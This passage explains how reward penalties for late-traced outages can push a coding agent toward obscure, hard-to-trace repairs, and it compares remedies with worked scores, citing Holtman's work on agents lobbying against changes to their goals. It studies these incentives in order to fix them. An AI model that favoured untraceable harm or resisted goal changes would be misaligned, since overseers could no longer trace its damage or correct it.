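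Legal liability can last much longer than a company's logs. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A person whose illness emerges in the twelfth year might therefore have a valid claim long after the company has deleted the relevant log. The directive entitles individuals to compensation, so it would not usually cover a business's losses from an outage.

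### Charging for harm that stays untraced

A developer could instead penalise repairs that are hard to trace, whether or not they cause an outage. In the example, a penalty of 0.6 points would lower the obscure repair's score to −0.2, just below the careful repair's. But reviewers would have to judge traceability in advance, and they might penalise the careful repair too, because a thorough fix often changes more code than a quick patch. If they also took 0.6 points from the careful repair, its score would fall to −0.78 and the obscure repair would again score higher.

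The agent could also learn to satisfy the reviewers without becoming any easier to trace. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, raised a similar objection to penalties for manipulation. Holtman argued that an agent whose goals people can change will look for loopholes in any such penalty if it has enough to gain from influencing those people. Holtman instead compensated the agent exactly for every change of goal, so that it had nothing to gain by interfering. In a simulated car factory, an agent without this compensation spent resources lobbying against a change, while one with it never did.

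If developers gave the agent extra reward to offset every penalty that followed a traced outage, it would have no reason to prefer untraced harm, but it would also have no reason to avoid outages.

A more promising option is to penalise every recent change that could have caused an unexplained outage. Dividing the 10 points equally among these changes can leave the incentive too weak. With five possible causes, the obscure repair scores −0.08 before counting its share of outages caused by other changes, which is still better than the careful repair's −0.18. If each possible cause loses the full 10 points, the obscure repair loses an average of 3 points for the outages it causes. Unexplained outages caused by other changes lower the score of all three repairs by the same amount on average, so the careful repair again scores highest.

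The list of suspected causes must include changes to other services, or the obscure repair would again go unpenalised. Penalising every listed repair in full also brings back the noise that makes late penalties hard to learn from, because a careful repair loses 10 points whenever it is on the same list as a bad one. Training would need many more episodes to average out this noise. In return, developers would no longer have to trace each outage to a single repair, although someone would still have to notice the outage.
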